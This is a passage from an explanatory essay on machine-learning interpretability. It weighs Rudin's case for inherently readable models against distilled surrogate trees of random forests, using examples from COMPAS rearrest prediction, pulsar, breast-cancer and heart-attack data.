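*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the explanations that the evidence cannot separate, rather than choosing one arbitrarily. Analysts can legitimately narrow the choice in advance, as the psychiatrist does by removing one of two interchangeable questions, but they should then present that question's absence as an assumption, not as a finding about the forest. The paper does not apply its framework to exploratory work or to studies of what people understand, so an analyst who only wants ideas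 to investigate further can be less strict.

### Should the teacher be readable to begin with?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2019) argues that analysts should avoid the problem altogether. If a readable student matched its teacher perfectly, nobody would need the teacher. If it doesn't, its explanation is wrong for some people, who have no way to know it. A student that agrees with the teacher 90% of the time mispredicts the teacher's output for one person in ten.

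She also points out that even a high-fidelity student may use different features from its teacher. A model that predicts rearrest might use age and criminal history but not race. Because those features are correlated with race, a student could imitate the model fairly well with a rule based on race, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the model uses race. A student could also make a biased model look fair by replacing race with a feature that seems harmless.

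Her alternative is to train a readable model directly and use it to make the decisions. She disputes the common belief that readable models must be less accurate, particularly for tabular data with meaningful features. In her example, a short rule list based on age, sex and previous offences predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS. She also argues that when many different models predict about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be readable.

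The exact trees for small forests support the first part of her argument. When the exact tree is short, as it is for the pulsar data, it could replace the forest if people need only the labels. When it has hundreds of leaves, as it does for one of the breast-cancer data sets, any tree short enough to read must sometimes disagree with the forest.

Evidence is mixed on whether readable models can be as accurate as black boxes. On the Boston house prices, Lu and Lee's ordinary tree had more than twice the squared error of the forest. In Spieker and colleagues' experiments, no linear model came within 15% of the best model's error on either data set, so none of the near-equal models was readable. But the experiments did not include short trees, rule lists or additive models with curves, the kinds of model Rudin's argument depends on.

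Distillation can produce the readable model that Rudin wants. On the heart-attack data, Lu and Lee's distilled tree predicted survival as well as its teacher, so a hospital could use the tree instead of the forest. Mairhöfer and colleagues found that SLIM students, which learn only from the forest's predictions, generally predicted numerical outcomes better than a decision tree fitted directly to those outcomes. The comparison favours SLIM because it has a linear model in each leaf, while the decision tree has only a constant. An analyst would need to fit the same kind of model directly to the outcomes to know whether learning from the forest helped.

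A readable model also does not remove the near ties. A different sample of patients could still give a tree with another root, as Breiman found for trees trained on data. The tree's path would show accurately how it made each prediction, which no student can guarantee for its teacher, but its root question would not be reliable evidence about the disease. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that approaches that judge a model by its usefulness, including using models that are readable from the start, can still lead to false discoveries if they lack a measure of uncertainty and a comparison against chance.

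Sometimes the person who needs the explanation has no say in which model makes the decisions. The researchers who audited COMPAS, for example, could not replace it with a rule list.
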